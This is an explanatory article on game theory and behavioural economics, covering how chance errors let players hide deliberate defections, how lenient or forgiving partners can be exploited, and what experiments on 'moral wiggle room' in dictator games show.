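# Using noise as cover for defection and the exploitation of lenient partners

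## What it means to hide a defection behind noise

In game theory and behavioural economics, a defection is an action that benefits the person who takes it and harms their partner, such as breaking an agreement. Noise means chance events that make an action come out differently from what someone intended, or look different from what they did. When a delivery arrives late, the customer often cannot tell whether the supplier had bad luck or served a better-paying client first. Researchers have asked whether people defect more when they could blame chance, and whether partners who excuse apparent accidents are worse off as a result.

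### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from a laboratory experiment at Harvard by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. A player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the partner 8, while defecting changes neither player's score.

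| Points for A, points for B | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 6, 6 | −2, 8 |
| **A defects** | 8, −2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A earns 2 more points by defecting, and the same holds for B. But if both defect, they get 0 each instead of the 6 each they would get by cooperating. In a single round, players who care only about their own points will defect. Repetition can change this, because each player can make cooperation in later rounds depend on what the partner does now. That requires knowing what the partner did, which noise makes harder.

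### Accidents in acting and accidents in seeing

Noise can change an action as someone carries it out. In the Harvard experiment, the computer switched each intended move to its opposite with a fixed probability, the error rate E, which was 1/8 in the main sessions. Players learned when their own move had been switched, but they saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one. Similarly, a friend who promises to help with moving house may fall ill. The friend knows why the help didn't arrive, but the person moving has only the friend's word for it. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) models a one-sided version, in which people who intend to cooperate sometimes lack the resources to do so, while intended defections always succeed.

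Noise can also enter when someone observes an action. Members of a team see the joint result but not each other's effort, so a colleague who worked hard on a failed project may look like a shirker. Firms that have agreed to restrict output see the market price but not their rivals' production, so a slump in demand can look like cheating. *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) studied this problem in a laboratory game. Each choice produced a public signal that was wrong 20% of the time. A player's earnings depended on the signal about the partner rather than the partner's real choice, so players could not work out from their pay what their partner had chosen.

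In both cases the person who acted knows more than the person who judges, and a deliberate defector can use that gap.

### How much one defection reveals

To work out how suspicious a partner should be, suppose the error rate is 1/8, four in five partners always intend to cooperate, and one in five always intends to defect. An honest partner then defects by accident in 1/8 of rounds. A defector is seen to defect in 7/8 of rounds, because errors turn the remaining moves into cooperation.

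After one observed defection, the chance that the partner is honest is the share of such cases that honest partners produce:

- honest partner, accident: 4/5 × 1/8 = 0.100
- defector, as intended: 1/5 × 7/8 = 0.175
- chance that the partner is honest: 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.175) ≈ 36%

After two defections in a row, each error probability enters twice:

- honest partner, two accidents: 4/5 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 0.0125
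- defector, twice as intended: 1/5 × 7/8 × 7/8 ≈ 0.153
- chance that the partner is honest: 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.153) ≈ 8%

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds that the partner is honest start at 4 to 1. Each observed defection divides them by seven, and each observed cooperation multiplies them by seven, so one defection followed by one cooperation returns them to 4 to 1, or an 80% probability.

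A single defection is thus some evidence against a partner, but far from proof. Over eight rounds, the expected length of a game in the Harvard experiment, an honest partner has about a 66% chance of defecting by accident at least once. A player who ended the relationship after the first defection would lose about two in three honest partners by mistaking accidents for deliberate defections.

The answer depends heavily on the starting share of defectors. One in five is an assumption, though not a strange one, since Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that between 14% and 29% of their players always defected, depending on the payoffs. If the share were one in twenty, the partner would be 73% likely to be honest after one defection and 28% likely after two. The calculation also allows only two types of partner. An honest player retaliating for someone else's accidental defection would look like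 a defector. A player who defected every other round would fit neither type, and a naive observer's estimate of the player's chance of being honest would swing between 36% and 80%.

### Leniency and forgiveness

Leniency means not retaliating after a partner's first apparent defection, and forgiveness means returning to cooperation after having retaliated. Everyday speech uses "forgiving" for both, but Fudenberg and colleagues measured them separately. They measured leniency by how often a player kept cooperating when both had cooperated until the other defected. They measured forgiveness by how often players who had answered a defection with one of their own went back to cooperating.

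A strategy can be lenient or forgiving without being both. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, defects right after the partner does but cooperates again as soon as the partner does, so it is forgiving but not lenient. A strategy that cooperates until two consecutive rounds each include a defection, then defects forever, is lenient but not forgiving. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row, is both. Grim, which defects forever after a single defection, is neither.

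A lenient player risks letting a partner's first defection go unpunished, whereas a forgiving player risks giving a known defector another chance to defect. Neither approach is safe in every setting. According to *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), noise makes forgiveness essential, but others can exploit it when cooperation is not valuable enough.

### Using an excuse and gaming a partner

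People often confuse two claims about noise. One is that people defect more when they could blame chance. From here on, "cover" means this extra defection. The other is that people work out how much defection a lenient partner will tolerate and then defect exactly that much, which is an exploitive strategy.

Tit-for-two-tats punishes only after two consecutive defections, so a player can exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation. With the payoffs in the table and no errors, the alternating player earns 8 and 6 in turn, an average of 7, which is 1 point a round more than under steady cooperation. The lenient partner earns −2 and 6, an average of 2, which is 4 points less. Errors make alternating riskier because an accident can turn the cooperative move into a second defection in a row. Even so, in simulations by Fudenberg and colleagues, alternating did better against tit-for-two-tats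 than tit-for-two-tats did against itself in all four payoff settings with a 1/8 error rate.

Exploiting a lenient partner doesn't require an excuse. In a game without errors, the alternating player does it openly. Hiding a defection behind noise doesn't require a lenient partner either. Someone who divides money once with a stranger, and takes more because the stranger might put the small share down to bad luck, has no later rounds in which to exploit the stranger's leniency. So people may use excuses in single encounters and still never test how much a patient partner will tolerate. Some of the Harvard participants described combining the two by cooperating at first and then defecting, in the hope that the partner would take the later defections for errors.

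### What a defector has to protect

The most obvious reason to hide a defection behind noise is to avoid punishment. A partner who is unsure whether the defection was deliberate may not retaliate.

People may also care what others think of them, even when those others can do nothing about it. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, model this using the dictator game, in which one person divides money between themselves and a passive recipient. Their dictator cares about money, fairness, and appearing fair to an audience. In an extended version, chance sometimes imposes a fixed low transfer, and the recipient cannot tell whether chance or the dictator set the amount. A dictator who wants to keep the money and still appear fair should then give exactly the amount that chance would have imposed. Any other low amount would reveal that the dictator chose it, so noise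 hides only defections that look like the accidents people expect.

Concern for reputation and fear of punishment are hard to separate when the other person can hit back. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, illustrates this with the ultimatum game, where a recipient can refuse an offer and leave both sides with nothing. A proposer with a large sum to divide may pretend it is small and offer half of the smaller amount. The proposer may want to look fair or may be trying to avoid a refusal. In a dictator game the recipient cannot refuse, so the tactical reason disappears.

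Self-image is the remaining motive. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews research that treats identity as a set of beliefs about oneself. On this view, people cannot observe their own character directly and infer it partly from their own actions, so they have a reason to avoid damning evidence even in private. *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2017) models how a person can avoid such evidence by declining to learn whether a selfish choice hurts anyone, and so go on believing that they would have behaved well had they known. The noise in the Harvard game gave players little help in deceiving themselves, because they knew which of their own moves chance had switched. Self-deception usually requires uncertainty about an act's consequences rather than about who is responsible for it.

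"Moral wiggle room" refers to features of a situation that let someone act selfishly without appearing selfish to others or to themselves. The phrase comes from Kuang, Dana and Weber's *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, in which participants could leave the link between their choice and its result uncertain, either to themselves or to the other person.

### Why less cooperation under noise does not prove cover

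In the Harvard experiment, with the payoffs in the table, players cooperated in 78% of rounds when there were no errors and 59% when the error rate was 1/8. This gap does not by itself show that players were hiding defections behind the errors. They cooperated in 82% of rounds at an error rate of 1/16, when they also had an excuse, and noise can reduce cooperation in at least three ways among players who have no interest in hiding anything.

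Noise lowers the return on cooperating. At an error rate of 1/8, two players who both intend to cooperate average 5.25 points each instead of 6, and two who both intend to defect average 0.75 instead of 0, so the gain from mutual cooperation shrinks from 6 points to 4.5. The temptation to defect in any one round shrinks proportionally, from 2 points to 1.5. The larger harm comes over time, as honest players also receive punishments meant for defectors. In a less generous version of the game, where a cooperator gives up 2 points and the partner gains only 3, a 1/8 error rate makes constant defection the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of play in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. A player may therefore defect in that game simply because they understand its incentives.

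Retaliating against accidental defections also lowers payoffs. If two players follow tit-for-tat and one defects by accident, the other copies that defection in the next round, and the first copies it back in the round after. They keep taking turns punishing each other until another accident interrupts them. Each averages 3 points a round instead of 6, and half of all moves are defections, although neither player intended to cheat.

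Pessimism is the hardest of the three to see in the data. If a player believes that everyone else always defects, the best reply is to always defect too, and noisy evidence is slow to correct that belief. With the payoffs in the table and an error rate of 1/8, 16% of players defected in more than 85% of their rounds, so they had little chance to learn that cooperation was worthwhile.

### Comparisons that come closer

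An experiment that isolates the effect of cover has to keep the payoffs and the frequency of accidents fixed and change only whether others can tell an accident from a choice. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, came close in a repeated game. They kept the 1/8 error rate and showed some players both what their partner had intended and what their partner had done. With the payoffs in the table, cooperation was 75% when intentions were visible and 59% when they were not. In the less generous version, it was 60% and 32%.

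Those gaps are an upper estimate at best, because visible intentions do more than remove excuses. They also end mistaken retaliation, and in the less generous version they make cooperation an equilibrium where it was not one before. They seem to help people learn, too, since opening cooperation rose over the session when intentions were visible but did not rise significantly when they were hidden. The opening move of each game gives the cleanest comparison, because the new partner has not yet done anything to retaliate against. With the payoffs in the table, the opening rates were 86% against 76%, a difference too small to rule out chance.

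Bao and colleagues varied the chance of exposure differently. In one version of their game, the two public signals always matched if both players had made the same choice, so a mismatch proved that someone had defected, and a lone defector faced a 68% chance of exposure in each round. In the other version, the signals were independent, so a mismatch never proved defection. The error rate was 20% in both. Cooperation was no higher in the version where defection could be exposed, even though theory favoured it there, partly because players punished mismatches harshly and were more lenient when they could not be sure. Because partners adjust to what they can see, cover is hard to measure in any game where they can respond.

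A dictator game avoids that difficulty. Spiekermann describes one that Ockenfels and Werner ran with 701 members of the public through the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt*. The sum to divide was either €1,000 or €3,000, and only some recipients would learn which. When the sum was €3,000, 7.6% of dictators gave exactly €500, half of the smaller sum, if the recipient would not learn the true sum, compared with 2.6% if the recipient would. Recipients could not retaliate and dictators had no future dealings with them to protect, so the 5-point difference is a fairly direct measure of cover from other people's judgement. It does not measure any cover that dictators needed from their own judgement, which would require varying what they knew, because they knew the true sum in both conditions.

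## Theory: how much forgiveness a partner can afford

A partner who excuses every apparent accident gives others a reason to cheat, but refusing to excuse any means punishing honest players for real accidents. How much a partner can safely forgive depends on what cooperation is worth, how often accidents happen, and how much of the other player's record the partner considers.

### Forgiving a fixed share of defections

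The simplest rule requires a memory of only one round. The player cooperates if the partner cooperated in the last round, and cooperates with probability g if the partner defected. The rule is tit-for-tat when g is 0 and unconditional cooperation when g is 1. A value in between makes the rule partly lenient and partly forgiving, since g applies to the partner's first defection and to every later one.

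Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed why a player might want g above 0. Tit-for-tat does drastically worse with even slight noise, and some unconditional generosity makes up for the loss without exposing the player to exploitation.

To find the largest safe g, suppose that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, that the game continues after each round with probability δ, and that the error rate is E. Suppose also that a forgiving player's partner intends to cooperate rather than defect in one round.

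- The chance that the partner really cooperates rises from E to 1 − E, so the expected cost to the partner is (1 − 2E)c.
- The forgiving player always intends to cooperate after a cooperation, but only with probability g after a defection. The chance that this player intends to cooperate in the next round therefore rises by (1 − 2E)(1 − g).
- Errors also affect the forgiving player's move, so the chance of real cooperation rises by only (1 − 2E)²(1 − g). That cooperation is worth b to the partner, and the next round happens with probability δ, so the expected gain is δ(1 − 2E)²(1 − g)b.

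The effects stop there, because the forgiving player looks back only one round. The partner has no reason to defect as long as the gain is at least as large as the cost. Dividing both by (1 − 2E) and rearranging gives the limit:

g ≤ 1 − c / (δ(1 − 2E)b)

If there are no errors and the game is certain to continue, the limit becomes 1 − c/b, the level that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund identified in 1992 for a rule they called generous tit-for-tat. The table applies the formula to the four payoff settings that Fudenberg and colleagues used, where δ was 7/8. The last column shows how often two players who both forgive at the limit would cooperate in a long game.

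| b/c | Limit on g, no errors | Limit on g, E = 1/8 | Cooperation at the limit, E = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 82.5% |
| 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 71% |
| 1.5 | 0.24 | none | – |

Noise makes forgiveness necessary but also reduces how much of it is safe. Errors make a partner's next move depend less on what a player intends now, so cooperation earns a smaller reward. At a ratio of 1.5, even tit-for-tat, which forgives no defection, punishes too weakly to make cooperation worthwhile, because that requires a ratio of at least 1.52.

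Where some forgiveness is safe, it greatly increases cooperation. Errors limit cooperation to 87.5% at most, and two tit-for-tat players would cooperate only 50% of the time in a long game. At a ratio of 4, forgiving 62% of defections closes most of the gap between those two rates.

"Safe" here means only that the partner gains nothing by defecting. A partner who defects anyway, out of spite or because they misunderstand the game, can still do a lot of damage. At the limit, with b = 8 and c = 2, a partner expects 40 points over a game whether they always intend to cooperate or always intend to defect, but the forgiving player expects 42.5 points in the first case and −2.5 in the second.

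A cautious player might therefore set g somewhat below the limit, but if both players do this, neither has an incentive to retaliate. Each player's best reply to such a forgiving partner is to cooperate in every round, even when the rule calls for retaliation. For the rule to be an equilibrium when both players use it, g must be exactly at the limit, where each player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

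Other forgiving rules also have limits. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* studies a strategy that retaliates once and then cooperates again whatever the partner does, in a game where the players take turns. Constant defectors cannot invade a population that uses this strategy if b/c exceeds (2 + E − E²)/(1 − 2E), where E is the error rate. This threshold is 2 without errors and about 2.8 when E is 1/8. In simulations with a 5% error rate and random starting populations, the forgiving strategy came to dominate in 33% of runs when b/c was 2, 77% when it was 3, and 93% when it was 5.

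### Why predictable leniency is easier to exploit

Tit-for-two-tats always forgives an isolated defection, so it exceeds the limit on forgiveness. If there are no errors, a partner who alternates between defection and cooperation avoids the cost c every other round and gains an average of c/2 per round, while the lenient player loses an average of b/2. With b = 8 and c = 2, these are the 1-point gain and 4-point loss described earlier.

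Errors reduce that gain from exploitation. At an error rate of 1/8, a planned alternation produces two consecutive defections about 11% of the time. In a long game, the alternating player averages 5.34 points a round, compared with 5.16 for someone who always intends to cooperate, so the gain falls from 1 point to about 0.2.

A more careful exploiter would defect only after their own previous move came out as cooperation. That raises the exploiter's average to 5.63 points and lowers the lenient player's to 2.34, compared with 5.27 against a steady cooperator. So tit-for-two-tats remains exploitable under noise, although few players in the Harvard experiment tried to exploit it.

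A player can remove this weakness by retaliating unpredictably against single defections, so that a cheat has no pattern to time their defections around. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, derived such a rule for a setting where strangers meet once and each sees a few of the other's past actions. Players cooperate if they see no defections, defect with an intermediate probability if they see one, and defect if they see two or more. The intermediate probability has to balance the immediate gain from defecting against the harm to the player's own record.

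The rule sustains full cooperation only if players see at least two of a partner's past actions and defecting is more tempting against a defector than against a cooperator. Heller and Mohlin found that if the temptation is greater against cooperators, a small fraction of players with fixed habits is enough to make constant defection the only stable outcome. This happens because players then prefer to cooperate with partners who have bad records, which rewards those who always defect. In the Harvard game, defecting saves 2 points whatever the partner does, so its payoffs fall on the boundary between the two cases.

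### The cheat who defects only now and then

A cheat who expects retaliation after two consecutive defections, or after any other striking pattern, can defect less often. Suppose a player intends to defect in one round out of four, chosen at random, and the error rate is 1/8. Their partner will see a defection in 1/4 × 7/8 + 3/4 × 1/8 of rounds, or about 31%, compared with 12.5% from an honest player. If the partner never retaliates, the cheat gains about 0.4 points a round and the partner loses 1.5.

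The partner needs a record of many rounds to tell these two players apart. By the standard sample-size formula, it takes about 25 rounds to catch 80% of the cheats while accusing no more than 5% of honest players. Because defections come in whole numbers, a workable rule is to count defections over 27 rounds and accuse any player with seven or more. This rule would accuse about 4% of honest players and catch 79% of the cheats.

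Games in the Harvard experiment lasted eight rounds on average, so only about 3% would be expected to reach a 27th round. Less frequent cheating takes even longer to detect. Someone who intends to defect in one round out of eight would end up defecting in 22% of rounds, and a partner would need about 90 rounds to meet the same standard of proof.

### Judging the long record

These calculations suggest a different kind of leniency, in which a partner overlooks individual defections but adds them up. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, worked out how this could succeed when the parties deal with each other indefinitely. The paper is about offences that people may commit by accident. For example, a taxpayer leaves some income off a return and claims to have forgotten it, and the authorities cannot tell whether this is true.

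If the taxpayer and the authorities meet only once, both available policies are bad. Strict penalties fall on people who made honest mistakes, and leniency encourages everyone else to make deliberate ones. In the repeated version, Rubinstein's authority punishes an offence only if the person's past record is also unreasonably bad. Let α be the probability of an accidental offence in any period. After t periods, the authority tolerates an offence rate of up to α plus this margin:

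√(2kα(1 − α) ln ln t / t)

Here k is a constant greater than 1 and ln is the natural logarithm. With an accident rate of 12.5% and k barely above 1, the tolerated share of offences is about 23% after 25 periods, 18% after 100, 14.6% after 1,000, and 13.2% after 10,000.

The margin has to shrink as repetitions accumulate, because luck averages out. Rasmusen (2001), in notes on Rubinstein's article, explains that after 1,000 repetitions even a rate slightly above the accident rate is strong evidence of deliberate offending. If the authority kept a fixed margin of, say, 5 percentage points, a person could commit enough deliberate offences to raise their rate by 2.5 points forever, and would almost certainly be punished only a finite number of times.

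But the authority can also shrink the margin too fast. An honest person's offence rate fluctuates around α by amounts that shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√t. With no margin, the authority would keep punishing honest people forever, because their rate would keep rising above α by chance. The slowly growing term ln ln t keeps the margin slightly larger than these fluctuations, so an honest person almost certainly faces only finitely many punishments.

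Rubinstein assumed that both sides care only about their average payoff over an infinite future. Under that assumption, a party gains nothing by cheating for a finite period, however long. Real people and firms care more about the near future, so they may find it attractive to cheat now and face the consequences in several years.

Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, dealt with this by dividing the relationship into review periods. His example is an employer who sees whether a worker succeeds or fails but not how hard the worker tried. The employer pays the agreed wage for R rounds regardless of results, then counts the successes. A worker who meets the quota starts a new review with a clean record. One who misses it gets the same fresh start only after a penalty phase, in which both sides revert to the less productive arrangement they would have without a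 continuing relationship.

The quota equals the number of successes that honest effort would produce on average, minus a margin for bad luck. Radner made the margin grow in proportion to R raised to a power between 1/2 and 1. The typical shortfall from bad luck grows with the square root of R, so in a long review an honest worker almost never misses the quota. The margin also grows more slowly than R, so the share of rounds in which a worker could shirk unnoticed falls towards zero.

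For example, suppose the honest failure rate is 12.5% and the margin is half of R^0.6. The employer would excuse about 8 extra failures in 100 rounds, 32 in 1,000 and 126 in 10,000, so the share of rounds excused falls from 8% to just over 1%. Over the same range, the margin rises from 2.4 to 3.8 times the typical size of chance fluctuations. When both sides are more patient, they can use longer reviews and come closer to full efficiency.

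Radner himself described a weakness in this approach. A worker who has already met the quota, or has fallen too far behind to meet it, has no reason to make an effort until the next review begins. Radner suggested paying a bonus for successes above the quota and making the penalty longer for larger shortfalls, but he did not know whether those changes would be enough to achieve the best possible result.

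Long reviews may also have little advantage over simpler arrangements in which everyone sees each result and adjusts straight away. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) found that the gains from review strategies are small under a condition about how well the results distinguish one player's deviations from another's. As players become more patient, the remaining inefficiency shrinks at the same rate in both.

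### Punishing when everyone knows that nobody cheated

Some groups have no record of what each member did. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that have agreed to restrict output to keep the price high. The firms see the market price but not their rivals' output or the random swings in demand, so they can't tell from a low price alone whether a rival produced too much.

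In their model, the firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, every firm raises its output to the level it would choose without an agreement. This price war lowers everyone's profits for a fixed number of periods, after which the firms restrict output again. A firm that secretly overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds if the extra risk of setting off a price war exactly offsets the extra profit from producing a little more.

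When that condition holds, no firm ever cheats, and every firm can work out that a low price reflects only weak demand. They still go through with the price war, because if they excused low prices on the ground that nobody had cheated, firms could overproduce without risk. Once the war has started, no firm gains by holding back while its rivals produce freely.

Suppose, for example, that two players in the Harvard game, with b = 8, c = 2 and an error rate of 1/8, agree that after any round with a defection, whoever made it, both will defect for one round and then start again. If both intend to cooperate, an accident triggers the punishment 23% of the time. If one of them intends to defect, the chance rises to 89%. That player gains 1.5 points at once but loses about 2.1 points in expected punishment, so neither player intends to defect. They still spend about 19% of a long game punishing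 each other for accidents, and they average 4.4 points a round instead of the 5.25 they would earn if they could trust each other completely.

Leniency therefore has to be based on how the other side would behave if they knew that forgiveness was coming, rather than on whether an accident is the likelier explanation, as in the probability calculations of the previous section. In Green and Porter's model, accidents are the only explanation for low prices, but forgiving them every time would destroy the agreement. The firms can still reduce the cost of punishing bad luck by agreeing to restrict output less, which lowers the temptation to cheat and lets them have fewer or shorter price wars.

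Green and Porter also drew a lesson for competition authorities from their model, in which recurring price wars are part of how collusion works. Many observers had taken these wars as a sign that attempts at collusion were failing. Later researchers tested the model's explanation against the records of real cartels.

### Reputations that wear away

So far the potential cheater has had no good reputation. Having one gives a player more room to cheat, because others will blame a lapse on chance. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, showed that such a reputation cannot last if the player would prefer to behave differently in a one-off encounter.

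In a model by Cripps and colleagues, a long-lived player, such as a firm, deals once with each of a series of customers. The customers don't know whether the firm is committed to always providing good quality or is an ordinary firm that cares only about its profits, but they see a noisy record of past quality. If they are already almost certain that the firm is committed, one bad result hardly changes their minds, so an ordinary firm can occasionally cut corners with almost no damage to its reputation. But the bad results add up, and the researchers proved that customers will almost surely learn in the end that an ordinary firm is ordinary.

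The error rate of 1/8 shows how slowly this may happen. At that rate, a player who never intends to defect still defects in 12.5% of rounds, and a player who intends to defect in one round out of twenty defects in 16.25%. An observer who knows both rates and is 99% sure of facing the first player would still be 98.7% sure after seeing one defection. If the partner were actually the second player, a typical observer's confidence would take about 770 rounds to fall to 50%.

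The ordinary firm cannot hide its type forever by always providing good quality. If customers expected both types to provide good quality every time, they would learn nothing from a bad result and would ignore it. The ordinary firm would then have no reason to keep its quality up. It must therefore provide poor quality at least some of the time, which eventually reveals its type.

Before that happens, the reputation can be very valuable. As Cripps and colleagues note, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1992 that a sufficiently patient player can earn nearly as much as if it were committed. The two results are consistent because the earlier one concerns average earnings from the start of the relationship, while the later one describes what eventually happens. The erosion also depends on the player's type staying fixed. If customers believe that the firm's management may change from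 time to time, they never become fully certain about it, and a reputation can survive indefinitely.

### Hiding among several suspects

When there are more than two parties, a victim may know that a defection was deliberate but not who committed it, so a defector can hide among the others. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies this problem with cyberattacks in mind. In its model, several potential attackers face one defender, who sees uncertain evidence about whether an attack took place and who was responsible. The defender gains by retaliating against the right attacker and loses by retaliating against the wrong one.

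Suppose the traces of an attack fit two suspects equally well. If both attack equally often, each is 50% likely to be responsible. If the first attacks three times as often as the second, the second is only 25% likely to be responsible. The defender becomes less willing to retaliate against the second suspect, who can then attack more with less risk of retaliation. Aggression by one party therefore encourages aggression by all the others, even if they have no contact or common interests.

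Baliga and colleagues give the example of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence attacked computer systems during the opening ceremony and used North Korean internet addresses to cast suspicion on North Korea, which already had a record of such attacks. In an extension of the model where attackers can imitate one another, the most aggressive attackers are the most likely to be imitated.

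The defender can raise a false alarm when there was no attack, miss a real attack, or blame the wrong party. In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. So does noticing more attacks, provided that this doesn't change how well the defender can identify the attacker. But better evidence can also weaken deterrence, because a defender who used to retaliate on reasonably good evidence may come to expect near-certain proof and let some attacks pass that it would once have answered. Noticing more attacks whose source is hard to identify can weaken deterrence too.

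If the defender can commit to a policy in advance, it does best to retaliate more after some kinds of attack and possibly less after attacks whose origin is especially ambiguous. It directs the extra retaliation at the attackers who are easiest to deter, either because their attacks are easy to trace or because they respond strongly to the threat. These are not necessarily the most aggressive attackers. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019), an article for policymakers, recommended that the United States retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and hold back when it isn't.

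## Experiments in which chance hides a selfish choice from others

The recipient in a dictator game cannot respond, so the dictator has no punishment to fear. A dictator who cared only about money would keep as much as possible, whether or not others could tell who was responsible. Several experiments have tested whether real dictators do this, comparing games in which only the dictator could have caused the recipient's small share with games in which something else could also have caused it.

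### Six dollars or five

Kuang and colleagues had each dictator choose between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. The players never learned each other's identity and played only once. When nothing obscured the payoffs or the dictator's role, 26% of dictators chose A. The researchers then changed the game in three ways.

In the hidden-payoff version, 32 dictators knew that A would pay them $6 and B $5, but not what the recipient would get. A coin toss had determined whether the recipient's payoffs were the same as in the original game or swapped, in which case A was better for both players. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% did not. Of those, 86% chose A, although it had a 50% chance of leaving the recipient with $1. In the games where the two players' interests conflicted, 63% of dictators chose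 A. Only 25% of those who had looked chose it, about the same as in the original game, compared with all of those who had not looked.

This version gives dictators two kinds of cover. The recipient cannot tell whether the dictator knew about the harm, and dictators who choose not to find out can tell themselves that there may have been no harm. Most later work on avoiding information has focused on the second.

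Another version put two dictators in charge of one recipient. If both chose A, the dictators got $6 each and the recipient got $1. If either chose B, all three got $5. *Moral Wiggle Room*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says the dictators were much more likely to choose A in this version, and suggests that people reveal their true preferences when nobody can single them out for blame.

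But the second dictator provides less cover than it seems. Tho Pesch (2023) points out in *Understanding moral wiggle room* that a recipient who gets $1 knows both dictators chose A. A selfish choice is hidden only when it fails because the other dictator chose B, in which case the recipient gets $5 anyway. The dictators may have chosen A more often because they felt less responsible or because they expected the other to be fair, and neither explanation involves hiding a choice.

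### When a computer may choose first

The third version comes closest to a case in which the dictator could blame chance. The computer could cut in before the dictator had decided and pick A or B with equal probability. The recipient saw the payoff but not who had picked it, so a recipient who got $1 could not tell whether the dictator had been selfish or just slow to decide. This is called plausible deniability, which means that others cannot tell whether someone chose a bad outcome or it happened by accident.

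The computer cut off 7 of the 29 dictators (24%) in this version. Of the other 22, 12 (55%) chose A, more than twice the rate in the original game.

The 22 dictators who made a decision may not be typical of all 29, because slow dictators may differ from quick ones. If all seven whom the computer cut off would have chosen B, 41% of the 29 preferred A, which is still 15 points above the 26% in the original game. If all seven would have chosen A, the share was 66%. Sampling error is a bigger concern, because 12 out of 22 choosing A is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 73%, and the 26% has its own margin of error.

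Dictators seem to have used chance as an excuse, though a well-informed recipient would probably have rejected it. Twelve dictators chose to leave the recipient with $1, and the computer would be expected to do so in half of the seven games it decided, or 3.5. A recipient who got $1 and knew these rates would therefore have been right to blame the dictator 77% of the time.

The seven slow dictators are harder to interpret. Waiting for the computer was worth $5.50 on average, and choosing A was worth $6. Since the recipient couldn't tell the difference, a dictator who cared only about money and the recipient's opinion should have chosen A immediately. Van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues suggest in *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (2010) that people who wait may be protecting their self-image, since they get a chance at the extra dollar without choosing it. Other evidence on this motive is mixed.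 According to tho Pesch, an experiment that Zachary Grossman published in 2015 varied both what others would learn and how likely the dictator's choice was to take effect. It found signs that people cared about how others saw them, but not about their self-image.

The computer treatment also differs from noise in a repeated game, because dictators could cause the "accident" themselves by doing nothing. In the Harvard game, the computer switched moves at a fixed rate that no player could influence.

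### Deniability or an odd procedure

These results might have little to do with deniability. In the hidden-payoff version, clicking the button took a little effort and delayed the payment, and some people may have stuck with the screen in front of them. In the computer version, a timer may have flustered people into choosing the larger number.

Larson and Capra (2009) tested the first objection with 54 students at Emory University. Instead of using a computer, they gave each dictator two paper folders, one marked as revealing the recipient's payoffs and the other as not revealing them. Every dictator had to open one, so looking took no more effort or time than not looking. The experimenters could not link any choice to the person who made it. The table shows how often dictators chose A when it really would leave the recipient with $1.

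| Dictators choosing A | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs visible from the start | 26% | 22% |
| Payoffs hidden unless the dictator looked | 63% | 78% |
| – among those who did not look | 100% | 100% |
| – among those who looked | 25% | 60% |

The effect appeared again when the procedure changed, so the button cannot explain it. But the replication was very small. Its percentages and reported p-value of 0.028 both fit a comparison of seven out of nine dictators with two out of nine. That p-value is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.057.

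The 60% in the last row comes from only about five people. Larson and Capra suggest it arose because recipients could not be sure whether the dictator had looked, so a dictator who looked and then took the extra dollar could still pass for someone who hadn't known.

The timer gave participants enough time to choose between two options. The cut-off times averaged 4 seconds and seldom differed from that by more than half a second. Van der Weele and colleagues used the same timer in two games in which participants responded to another player's trust or to that player taking their money, and the computer had to make only 2 of 256 decisions.

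The timer did not make those participants less trustworthy either, which it should have done if pressure alone made people selfish. Experiments disagree, though, about whether deniability matters to people who have just been trusted. In another trust experiment, Regner (2016), *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room*, participants knew about the timing and clicked a button when they were ready to start. The computer still cut off 4 of 24 in the first stage, none of them before 4 seconds had passed, so some people do seem to let the time run out.

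Neither of these experiments repeated the computer treatment in a dictator game, so the 55% figure still comes only from the original 22 decisions. Better support comes from experiments with no timer or hidden payoffs. Van der Weele and colleagues cite one by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber in which dictators could pay a small fee to avoid the game. Sharing fell from 61% to 23% when they had this option. Andreoni and Bernheim note that in similar experiments many dictators gave up part of the money to opt out, as long as the recipient would not find out.

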